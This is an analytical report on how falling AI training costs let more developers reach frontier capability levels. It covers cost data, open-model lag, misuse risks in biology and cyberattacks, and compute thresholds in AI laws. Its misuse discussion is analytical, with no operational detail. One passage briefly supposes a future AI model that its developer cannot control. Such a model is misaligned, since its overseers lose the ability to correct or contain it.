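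Companies can keep such advantages after they lose their technical lead. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, and customers may stay with those products even if a competitor's model is just as good. Developers who can train a model because of the access effect may therefore still be unable to make a living from it.

### Does cheaper training reduce spending?

If the leaders responded to better methods by spending less, followers could catch up more easily. Many commentators expected such spending cuts in early 2025, when DeepSeek matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total.

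An essay from Epoch AI agrees that spending will probably rise, but argues that the analogy doesn't prove it. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use, because the rebound in demand is too small to cancel the saving. According to the essay, the outcome for AI depends on whether it is a gross substitute or a gross complement for the other things people buy. If it is a substitute, buyers spend a larger share of their money on it when its price falls, as a firm might if AI could do work that it now pays people to do. If it is a complement, the share falls, as it would for an office that needs only one writing assistant per employee and won't buy more when the price drops.

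Computing has behaved in both ways. Its cost fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. In the United States, spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, which suggests a substitute. That share then fell to about 0.6%, although computing kept getting cheaper. According to the essay, this happened because people eventually had most of the devices they could use.

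For AI, the essay's main evidence is that spending on compute has recently risen more than a thousandfold while methods improved rapidly. This refutes the claim that better methods always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that better methods caused the increase, since investors might have spent even more if training had stayed inefficient. The essay does offer a plausible mechanism, which is that better methods raise the expected performance of a very large training run and so make it a better investment. This applies to DeepSeek's changes to model design, but much less to distillation, which mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper.

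Economists can measure the rebound with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives that total spending on AI services rises as their price falls only if this elasticity is above 1. For a constant elasticity ε, a tenfold fall in price multiplies spending by 10^(ε − 1).

The closest measurements come from cloud computing, and most are below 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) lists an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, a newer set of averages between 0.63 and 0.94, and another estimate of about 0.5. At 1.2, a tenfold price cut would increase spending by about 60%, but at 0.5 it would reduce spending by two thirds. These studies measured demand for rented virtual machines, so they are a poor guide to how much a company would pay to train the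 best model in the world. They do show that a rebound above 1 can't be assumed.

The case for a strong rebound in AI therefore depends on what future models can do. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware. If AI could replace most human work, the essay argues, firms would have reason to spend on compute what they now spend on wages. If progress stalled at roughly the level of chatbots, demand would level off and further savings would reduce spending on compute.

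In the first case, the leaders put their savings into larger runs, which widens the compute gap between them and their followers. Their demand also raises the price followers pay to rent compute, as happened in 2026. In the second, the leaders have little reason to scale up, and followers get closer to them. But followers might then have fewer new savings to copy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that progress in methods would slow substantially if training runs stopped growing.

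### Reaching a level and closing on the frontier

More followers can reach a fixed level of capability even if they are getting no closer to the best current model. Their reaching that level matters if it is enough to cause harm or to run a useful service. A company or state that has to compete with the best model's owner also needs to know whether the gap to that model is closing.

If the requirement falls 16-fold a year, the follower with 10^24 FLOP matches today's 10^26 FLOP model in 1.7 years. If the leader's training compute meanwhile grows fourfold a year, close to the historical rate that Fogelson and colleagues use, the leader trains a model with 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in two years, and the follower needs another 2.7 years after that to match it. The follower eventually reaches every level, but each year of scaling by the leader adds half a year to the wait. To keep the wait from growing,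 the follower would have to increase its own compute fourfold a year too.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. For training, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sketches a scenario in which a leading run in 2026 costs about 40 times as much as reproducing "good enough" earlier capabilities, rising to several thousand times as much by 2030. These projections depend on the scenario's assumptions about memory prices and open models.

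A state that can't match the leaders' spending can still, as *Sovereign by necessity?* puts it, "always build last year's model". How far behind that leaves it depends on how fast the leaders move. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of whether rival countries could agree to slow AI development, measures the distance as calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current capability. Its model assumes that the follower advances in two ways:

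follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term represents knowledge that spreads from the leader at a rate set by δ, and the term is zero if the follower is ahead. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, everyone receives the same improvements whatever their position. In this model, a follower that is further behind has more to copy, which limits how far a leader can pull away. A leader that slows down for safety reasons gives its rival less to copy but doesn't slow the rival's own research, so the gap can close even when almost no knowledge spreads.

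## What followers need besides compute, and who has caught up

The waiting times in the previous section apply only if a follower who can pay for one training run can also carry it out. A developer also has to pay for the experiments that come before the run, and needs data, experienced engineers and a cluster that keeps working for weeks.

### The price of a run and the price of a programme

The best-known training cost is the roughly $5.6 million for the model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases this figure on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours and post-training only 5,000. On the company's 2,048 chips, the whole run would take 57 days.

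The arithmetic supports the figure, though some commentators doubted it. The model used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, which requires 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. To finish in the stated time, the chips had to sustain about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is unremarkable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million chip-hours from its own formulas.

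The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, at 2024 prices. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much the rest costs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research and development (R&D) compute before they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of training the models each company released, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

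| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The companies spent the rest on test runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of the spending shown in the table, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

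If DeepSeek divided its spending in similar proportions, a final run of $5.6 million would imply compute spending of $25 million to $58 million for the whole programme. This estimate is rough because the shares cover all of a company's work in a year, not the development of one model. Compute is also only part of the cost, making up 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of R&D compute. Final runs would therefore be roughly 10% of MiniMax's total spending and 7% of Z.ai's.

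### What a recipe saves

A recipe can spare a follower many failed experiments, though it doesn't change the price of the final run. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pioneer spends $10 million on the final run and $90 million on experiments, with four fifths of the experiment money going to ones that lead nowhere. A follower who knows which experiments worked, and repeats only those, spends $28 million instead of $100 million.

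The final run would then use 36% of the follower's compute, compared with 10% of the pioneer's. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and they consider three companies with wide margins of error too few to draw a conclusion. Both Chinese companies also do their own research, which would hide some of the compute they save by following.

The successful experiments often took little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used for the paper that introduced each. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $80 at autumn 2026 rental prices. A quarter of the methods took almost no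 compute, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and don't require training a whole model, although some need many chips for a short test.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so the figures leave out failures and most of the later tests of whether a method still works in a very large run. That omitted work probably accounts for much of the difference between an $80 paper and a $5 billion research budget, and a follower with a good recipe can skip it. A follower who wants to add new methods faces rising costs, since the compute used in the catalogued papers grew by about 2.5× a year.

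Followers can catch up with only partial information about how a model was built. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-shape program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

### What a recipe leaves out

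Private data is the most obvious thing followers lack. Some of it is licensed, and a company that pays to train on a publisher's archive gets permission only for itself. Followers have to negotiate their own licences, use public text or take the legal risk of training without permission.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a developer can release. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published the training text for its Olmo 3 models along with the code, the training logs and intermediate versions of the weights. The text includes a cleaned collection of 9 trillion tokens for pre-training and worked solutions generated by other models, which followers can use without access to those models.

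Followers also need tasks for reinforcement learning and programs that check the results. The Allen Institute published its own, along with its code for this stage. But Ettinger and colleagues report that the theory is still poorly developed, so they had to run several experiments to find the right settings for each base model. A follower with a different base model would have to repeat at least some of that search. This matters more than it used to because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from post-training.

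Even with a published recipe, a developer still has to keep its cluster running reliably. The main training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 chip-hours. At the speed the team reports for normal operation, training on 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000, so crashes, restarts and other engineering problems used up around a fifth of the chip-hours. The team lost at least another day to instability during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, by contrast, never had to return to an earlier version of its model during its training run, and it wrote its own software to keep its H800s calculating while they exchanged data.

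That kind of skill depends on engineers with tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down. Followers can hire these engineers, but they are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, well over twice the estimated cost of a full year of its final training runs.

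Finally, a finished model needs compute to run. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and at one byte each they don't fit into the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s. One copy therefore takes two servers, which cost about $380,000 a year at $2.74 per chip-hour. A business with many customers needs far more servers. Anthropic spent an estimated $2.7 billion running its models in 2025, two thirds of what it spent on R&D compute. But a government or criminal group that wants the model only for its own use can manage with a few copies.

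### Training from scratch and adapting weights

All these costs are much lower for a developer who starts from someone else's weights. Training a 32-billion-parameter model further on 4 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers is enough to pass on a good deal of reasoning ability. This takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs roughly $1,500 at autumn 2026 rental prices. Training the same-sized Olmo 3 from scratch took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, some 1,400 times as much.

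A count of followers has to separate models trained from scratch from those made by further training someone else's model. Stable Beluga 2, released by the British company Stability AI in 2023, is Meta's Llama 2 with extra training, and it scores slightly better than the original on Epoch AI's capability index. Counting it as a British model would credit Britain with the original training run, which Meta, an American company, paid for.

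The full Olmo 3 run, from the start of training to the first finished reasoning model, took 56 days on 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out most of the research, since the team had already worked out its recipe on smaller models. Their paper has more than 60 authors.

### Who has reached each level

The table below counts only developers that, as far as outsiders can tell, trained their own base models. The first row counts any model trained with compute within a factor of two of GPT-3's. The other rows use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. Each date is for a model that reached the level, though not always the developer's first to do so.

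| Level | Other American developers | Developers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| About GPT-3's compute: 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (OpenAI, May 2020) | Google DeepMind, Meta | BigScience, a French-led project (July 2022, 3.7 × 10^23); Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates (2023, 2.4 × 10^23); Alibaba, Baichuan and 01.AI, China (September–November 2023, 2.0 to 6.1 × 10^23) |
| GPT-4's score: 126 (OpenAI, March 2023, 2.1 × 10^25) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek (December 2024, 3.3 × 10^24), then Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, all China |
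| o1's score: 143 (OpenAI, December 2024, compute undisclosed) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Alibaba (July 2025, 4.8 × 10^24); Moonshot (November 2025, 4.2 × 10^24); DeepSeek (December 2025, 4.2 × 10^24); Z.ai (December 2025, 4.4 × 10^24) |
| GPT-5's score: 150 (OpenAI, August 2025, perhaps 6.6 × 10^25) | Google DeepMind (November 2025), Anthropic (February 2026), Meta (April 2026) | Moonshot and Alibaba, China (April 2026, compute undisclosed) |

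At least nine developers had passed o1's level by the end of May 2026, and at least six had passed GPT-5's. A seventh, Z.ai, fell short of GPT-5 by less than a tenth of a point, far less than the index's margin of error. All of these developers are American or Chinese. The four Chinese companies that passed o1 did so with almost the same amount of compute and within six months of one another.

The French company Mistral came close to the second level. Its Mixtral 8x22B scored 121 in April 2024, about the same as a later version of GPT-4. Training it took perhaps 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Estimates of undisclosed training compute can be weak. For example, Epoch AI once put Z.ai's GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by multiplying a published amount of text by a guess at the number of parameters.

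Publicly funded projects have mostly stayed at lower levels. BigScience trained its model, BLOOM, on a French public supercomputer, and the Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. More recently, Swiss public universities trained Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and is also fully open. Ettinger and colleagues tested it on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. Apertus scored 0.1%, compared with 78.1% for the best Olmo 3 model, which has less than half as many parameters.

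Most of that difference comes from reasoning, which the Swiss team hadn't trained its model to do. The Allen Institute's previous model scored only 0.9% on the same competition. On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, the gap was much smaller, with Apertus scoring 70% and Olmo 3 scoring 86%. A national project can therefore pay for a large pre-training run and still be far behind if it lacks the later training stages. The next such project can start from Olmo 3's published data and code, which helps a good deal.

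Since 2023, every model that led the index has been American, and the best Chinese model has trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database, as of August 2026.

### How far open models trail

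Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight model trails the best model overall. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was about three months. Between January and May 2026, it was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day, the researchers take the best open model and find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the index has a margin of error, they recalculate it many times from resampled benchmark results. They count an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the lag would be six months if the open model's central score had to be higher than the leading model's.

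The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven for cyber capabilities.

A calendar lag measures how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level, so a lag of four months doesn't mean that an open developer will match today's best model in four months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this lag with the forward-looking gap, the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial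 Analysis index in June 2026, matched a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long Z.ai would take to reach that score.

Past catch-up times varied widely. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4 with an open model, but DeepSeek released the first strong open reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Open models have since become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

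### Many followers or a few more rich ones

The lag doesn't measure how many developers could train such a model, because the calculation uses only the best open model on each day. If just one company published its weights, and was always four months behind, the lag would be four months. The lag also depends on what companies choose to publish. Meta used to release the weights of its leading models, but when it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it sold access instead. Such a decision can lengthen the lag even if no developer has lost the ability to train.

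The companies that keep the lag short have a lot of money. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, and DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip exports were. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025 and brought in $27 million in revenue, so it depended on investors who could afford large losses.

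The followers look poor only in comparison with the leaders. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (*Our latest work*) and that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for the year. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can narrow the gap several-fold through better methods, copying and distillation, but probably can't close it.

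So far, cheaper training has mainly let a few more rich companies reach each new level, nearly all of them in two countries. Olmo 3 is the best evidence that this group could grow, since its final run cost less than $3 million and anyone can study how its developers did it. But training it still took a specialised institute with exclusive use of a thousand chips. Far more people have gained access to these capabilities by downloading weights than by training their own models.

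## When cheaper training becomes dangerous

Cheaper training becomes dangerous only if it gives a harmful ability to someone who will misuse it or handle it carelessly. Another company that can train a good coding assistant, for example, does not threaten public safety. How soon the danger could arise depends on whether causing the harm requires a certain level of ability or an advantage over someone else's model.

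### A fixed level or a lead over the defender

Danger is absolute when any model above a certain level of capability gives its user enough help to cause serious harm, however good other people's models are. For example, if a model could guide a poorly trained group through making a biological weapon, its guidance would be just as useful to them even if a government laboratory had a better model.

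In some cases, the harm an attacker can do with a model depends on how it compares with the defender's. For example, a model that finds software flaws does little damage if the target has already used a stronger model to find and repair the same flaws.

If danger is absolute, the dangerous level of capability stays fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls, so followers reach it one after another. If danger is relative, cheaper training also improves the defender's model (the performance effect), and an attacker who gains no more than the defender stays just as far behind. But attackers rarely target the owner of the best model. They are more likely to target a hospital or a small firm with old software, whose defences may not have improved at all.

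Defenders can sometimes raise the absolute level of capability an attacker needs from a model. For example, if companies that make DNA to order check each request for dangerous sequences, an attacker also has to get past the check. If that raised the compute needed to train a sufficiently helpful model tenfold, it would delay the danger by about two years at a 3× annual fall in the compute requirement, but by only ten months at 16×. An obstacle that no advice can remove, such as the lack of a laboratory, would last much longer.

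### The case for alarm

The argument for alarm is older than large language models. Yudkowsky (2006), an early writer on AI risk, proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science" in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months.

Yudkowsky's remark was about computing power, not weapons. He argued that faster computers let people build AI with less understanding of how it works, but don't help them make it safe. He worried mainly about systems that their makers could not control. He gave no data for the rate, and the line is better read as a joke with a serious point than as a measured trend.

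His chapter also explains why a single actor might matter so much. If careless developers can do only limited damage, it is enough for most developers to be careful. If any one of them could cause a global catastrophe, all of them have to be careful, which Yudkowsky thought impossible to achieve. He compared this to dealing through a deck of cards, where the ace of clubs eventually turns up.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, extends this kind of worry to technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely,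 unless society leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global GDP that lasts over a decade.

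In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He then considers weapons that are harder to make than the imagined bomb. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions after a single release, one successful group would be enough to devastate civilisation. A more destructive incident can therefore threaten civilisation even if it is harder to cause.

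Cheaper training would create this sort of vulnerability if some model made such a task easy enough. Take the invented budgets from the earlier example, with three companies able to afford a model at first, then 20 more organisations, then perhaps 3,000 small groups. Assume that each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

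P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

where n is the number of actors. This gives 0.3% for three actors, 2.3% for 23 and about 95% for 3,023. If each actor's chance is one in a million instead, the last figure falls to 0.3%. The case for alarm therefore needs a model that really does make mass harm feasible, as well as enough actors likely to cause it. Nobody has measured either of these.

Careless actors could be as dangerous as hostile ones. Pilz and colleagues consider a future model that its developer can't control. The leading company might recognise the problem and choose not to deploy it, but as costs fall, someone else might eventually build a similar model.

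Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, questions the related claim that technology is steadily enabling small groups to do more damage. Its writer had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. This is a fair objection to treating Yudkowsky's line as an established law, but it is weaker against Bostrom, because a black ball could appear without any earlier trend.

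### The case for time to adapt

Large developers usually reach a new level of capability first, so defenders can prepare during the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe, before others catch up. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, called this period an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay. She argued that governments should plan to use it well, because trying to stop a capability from spreading takes more and more intrusive controls as its cost falls.

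Society could use the time for what Bernardi and colleagues (2024) call societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. It can make harmful use less likely, defend against it when it happens, or repair the damage afterwards. For attacks on hospital computers, this might mean prosecuting criminals who sell stolen passwords, repairing software flaws and keeping backups that attackers can't reach.

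In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy way to cause destruction, and closes when protection becomes affordable. On this account, a vulnerability may never open if defenders finish building protections before the capability spreads.

The plan relies heavily on the leading companies. Pilz and colleagues want them to test their models for dangerous abilities, share the results with governments and help build defences. They also want the companies to let selected researchers study the models under supervision instead of publishing the weights. But a company can warn only about the abilities it has found, and some may be discovered only after many people, including malicious ones, have started using the model.

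A company may have little commercial reason to build defences for everyone else, in which case governments would have to pay for them. Some defences also need legal permission. A program that protects a power company may need access to its private network and authority to act without waiting for human approval. One that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

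The length of the critical period depends on the attacker. By the earlier formula, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs about one to four years to catch up, while a wealthy state or company starts with compute much closer to the leader's and catches up sooner. If a developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, the critical period ends for everyone that day. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months.

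### Quick repairs and slow ones

Defence should be easiest in software, where one repair can protect every copy of a program. A leading developer can use its model to find flaws in widely used programs and report them to the maintainers, who can fix them before anyone finds the same flaws with a weaker model.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on its cyber tasks. That gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have before anyone can download comparable abilities. The estimate comes from two models and one set of tests, so the gap may be different for the next ability. Test scores also don't show how well a model would do against an actively defended network.

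A few months is long enough to write most fixes, but users still have to install them. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but the attack still disrupted hospitals and companies around the world two months later because many had not installed the update. Some factory and medical equipment has to be taken out of service to be updated. The AISI interval may therefore be enough for a well-run company, but owners of old equipment will remain exposed however early the leading developer gives its warning.

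Biological defence takes longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and that December Britain began vaccinating the public with a vaccine that had proved effective in a large trial. This was exceptionally fast, but still longer than open models have recently lagged behind the best closed models, and supplying the whole world took much longer. A better model might speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

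Pilz and colleagues doubt that a better model is enough to defend against biological threats. Even a very capable protein predictor, they write, might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. They also cite a review of military technologies by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who found that the balance between attack and defence varied a great deal as both sides invested more. An AI lead that protects software may therefore be of little use in other fields.

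Once models approach the highest useful performance on a task, the leader's advantage in quality disappears. The leader can still run many more copies than an attacker, but this helps more with searching millions of files for flaws than with vaccination, where every patient needs a physical dose. Biological defences that take years therefore have to start before anyone knows which model will make them necessary. These include screening DNA orders and controlling access to certain laboratory equipment, which work against attackers whether or not they use AI.

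### Harm from models on ordinary computers

Some harmful uses already need so little compute that a further fall in training costs hardly matters. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, looked at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to reach 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The highest-scoring model averaged 52%.

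This measures the compute needed to run a model, and is only weak evidence of the compute needed to train one. A small model such as Qwen3-8B can take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses enough text. For each score, Puri also used the 25th-percentile size among the models that reached it, not the smallest size, and he acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

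Puri then estimated the compute needed for various kinds of fraud, disinformation and other digital abuse, basing the scale of each campaign on past cases. He measured how much work a chip does to generate text, images and sound, and varied assumptions such as the size of the model. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017, would have been enough for even the highest estimates, and he estimates that such a cluster would cost thousands of dollars second-hand. The ordinary business and research jobs he measured for comparison, such as predicting protein structures, all took more compute than the campaigns.

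The main weakness is that Puri assumed models of this size could do the job. He says this is not yet fully proven but cites some evidence. In one experiment, political messages from an open model with only 7 billion parameters were as persuasive as those from many larger models. In another, people recognised fake faces generated by a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, little better than guessing.

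For these uses, the danger depends largely on a model's absolute level of ability, and small models have probably already reached the level needed. The study is good evidence that harmful abilities can spread to ordinary computers. But it is not evidence of an ability to kill on a large scale, which the case for alarm requires, because the campaigns it covers are digital and mostly resemble crimes people already commit without AI.

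### Novices in a laboratory

It is harder to test whether AI helps unskilled people with dangerous biology, because a model's answers to exam questions don't show what its user could do in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues measured this directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 language models, and the other had only the internet.

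Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. By a standard calculation, those counts are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a fifth as likely to almost three times as likely. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant either. A larger trial, or easier tasks that more people could finish, would have given a clearer answer.

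Open models have since caught up with the models in the trial, so the result is somewhat reassuring about abilities that have already spread. It doesn't show how much today's best models would help, and no comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that most of the novices lacked and might benefit from different kinds of advice.

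### Biological models that need little compute

Large developers usually reach dangerous abilities first, but specialised biological models can be an exception. AlphaFold's training run used 10^20 FLOP, which would cost about $190 to rent at $2.74 per H100-hour. A gaming card could perform that many operations in under three weeks, ignoring its limited memory. Compute is therefore hardly an obstacle to repeating a run of that size, though these figures leave out the research that made AlphaFold possible.

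AlphaFold is useful throughout medicine. Pilz and colleagues are more concerned about models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with those of its host. Such models could help weapon designers and may also need little compute. If a university group developed one first, no large company would have noticed the danger earlier, and there would be no critical period in which to prepare.

Some biological models are much larger. Pilz and colleagues also cite xTrimoPGLM, a 2023 protein model with 100 billion parameters, comparable in size to many large language models. Falling training costs could still matter for such models. For the small ones, the scarce inputs are more likely to be good experimental data and people who know how to use the output.

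That need for expertise limits who can misuse them. Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that language models could enable more people to cause biological harm, whereas specialised design tools could increase the harm experts can do. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested only the first risk. A general model that could operate design tools for an unskilled user would combine the two risks.

### Who would train a model to do harm

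A criminal or terrorist group would rarely have good reason to train its own model. Training a model like Olmo 3 from scratch costs well over a thousand times as much as adapting finished weights of the same size, and using the weights unchanged requires no training. Downloaded models also have an advantage over paid services, because no company can monitor how they are used. Puri notes that OpenAI has closed accounts that hackers were using for cyberattacks, and he expects such measures to make offline models more attractive to attackers.

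If open models reach the frontier's current cyber abilities about as quickly as AISI's tests suggest they reached past ones, a group that can wait half a year will probably get those abilities for free instead of paying to train a model. Training makes sense for an attacker that has enough money and skilled staff, needs an ability that no open model has, and can't buy or steal it. That description fits some states and perhaps a few large companies. It could also fit a small group of experts who want a specialised biological model and have the data for it.

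Most developers who follow a published recipe don't want to harm anyone, but they may still add more to the danger than attackers who train their own models. Any developer that reaches a dangerous level could publish its weights or fail to protect them from theft. At least nine developers had passed o1's level by the end of May 2026, and any one of them could have made that level available to everyone. As training gets cheaper, more developers join this group, and each makes its own decisions about testing, security and release.

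If the leading companies all kept a dangerous model's weights secret, an attacker who could not train a model would have to wait for a follower to build one as capable and then release or lose its weights. How long the leaders' secrecy protected anyone would therefore depend largely on how quickly followers caught up.

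## Fixed compute thresholds in law

A later developer who matches a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute may also escape laws written with the original model in mind. The European Union's AI law uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the AI laws of three American states use 10^26 FLOP. At autumn 2026 rental prices, training runs of these sizes cost about $19 million and $190 million.

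### Four laws and their thresholds

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Every developer must publish a transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state its assessment of the risks from using its own models internally | The state legislature |
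| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | The state legislature |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Duties on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, similar to California's | The state legislature |

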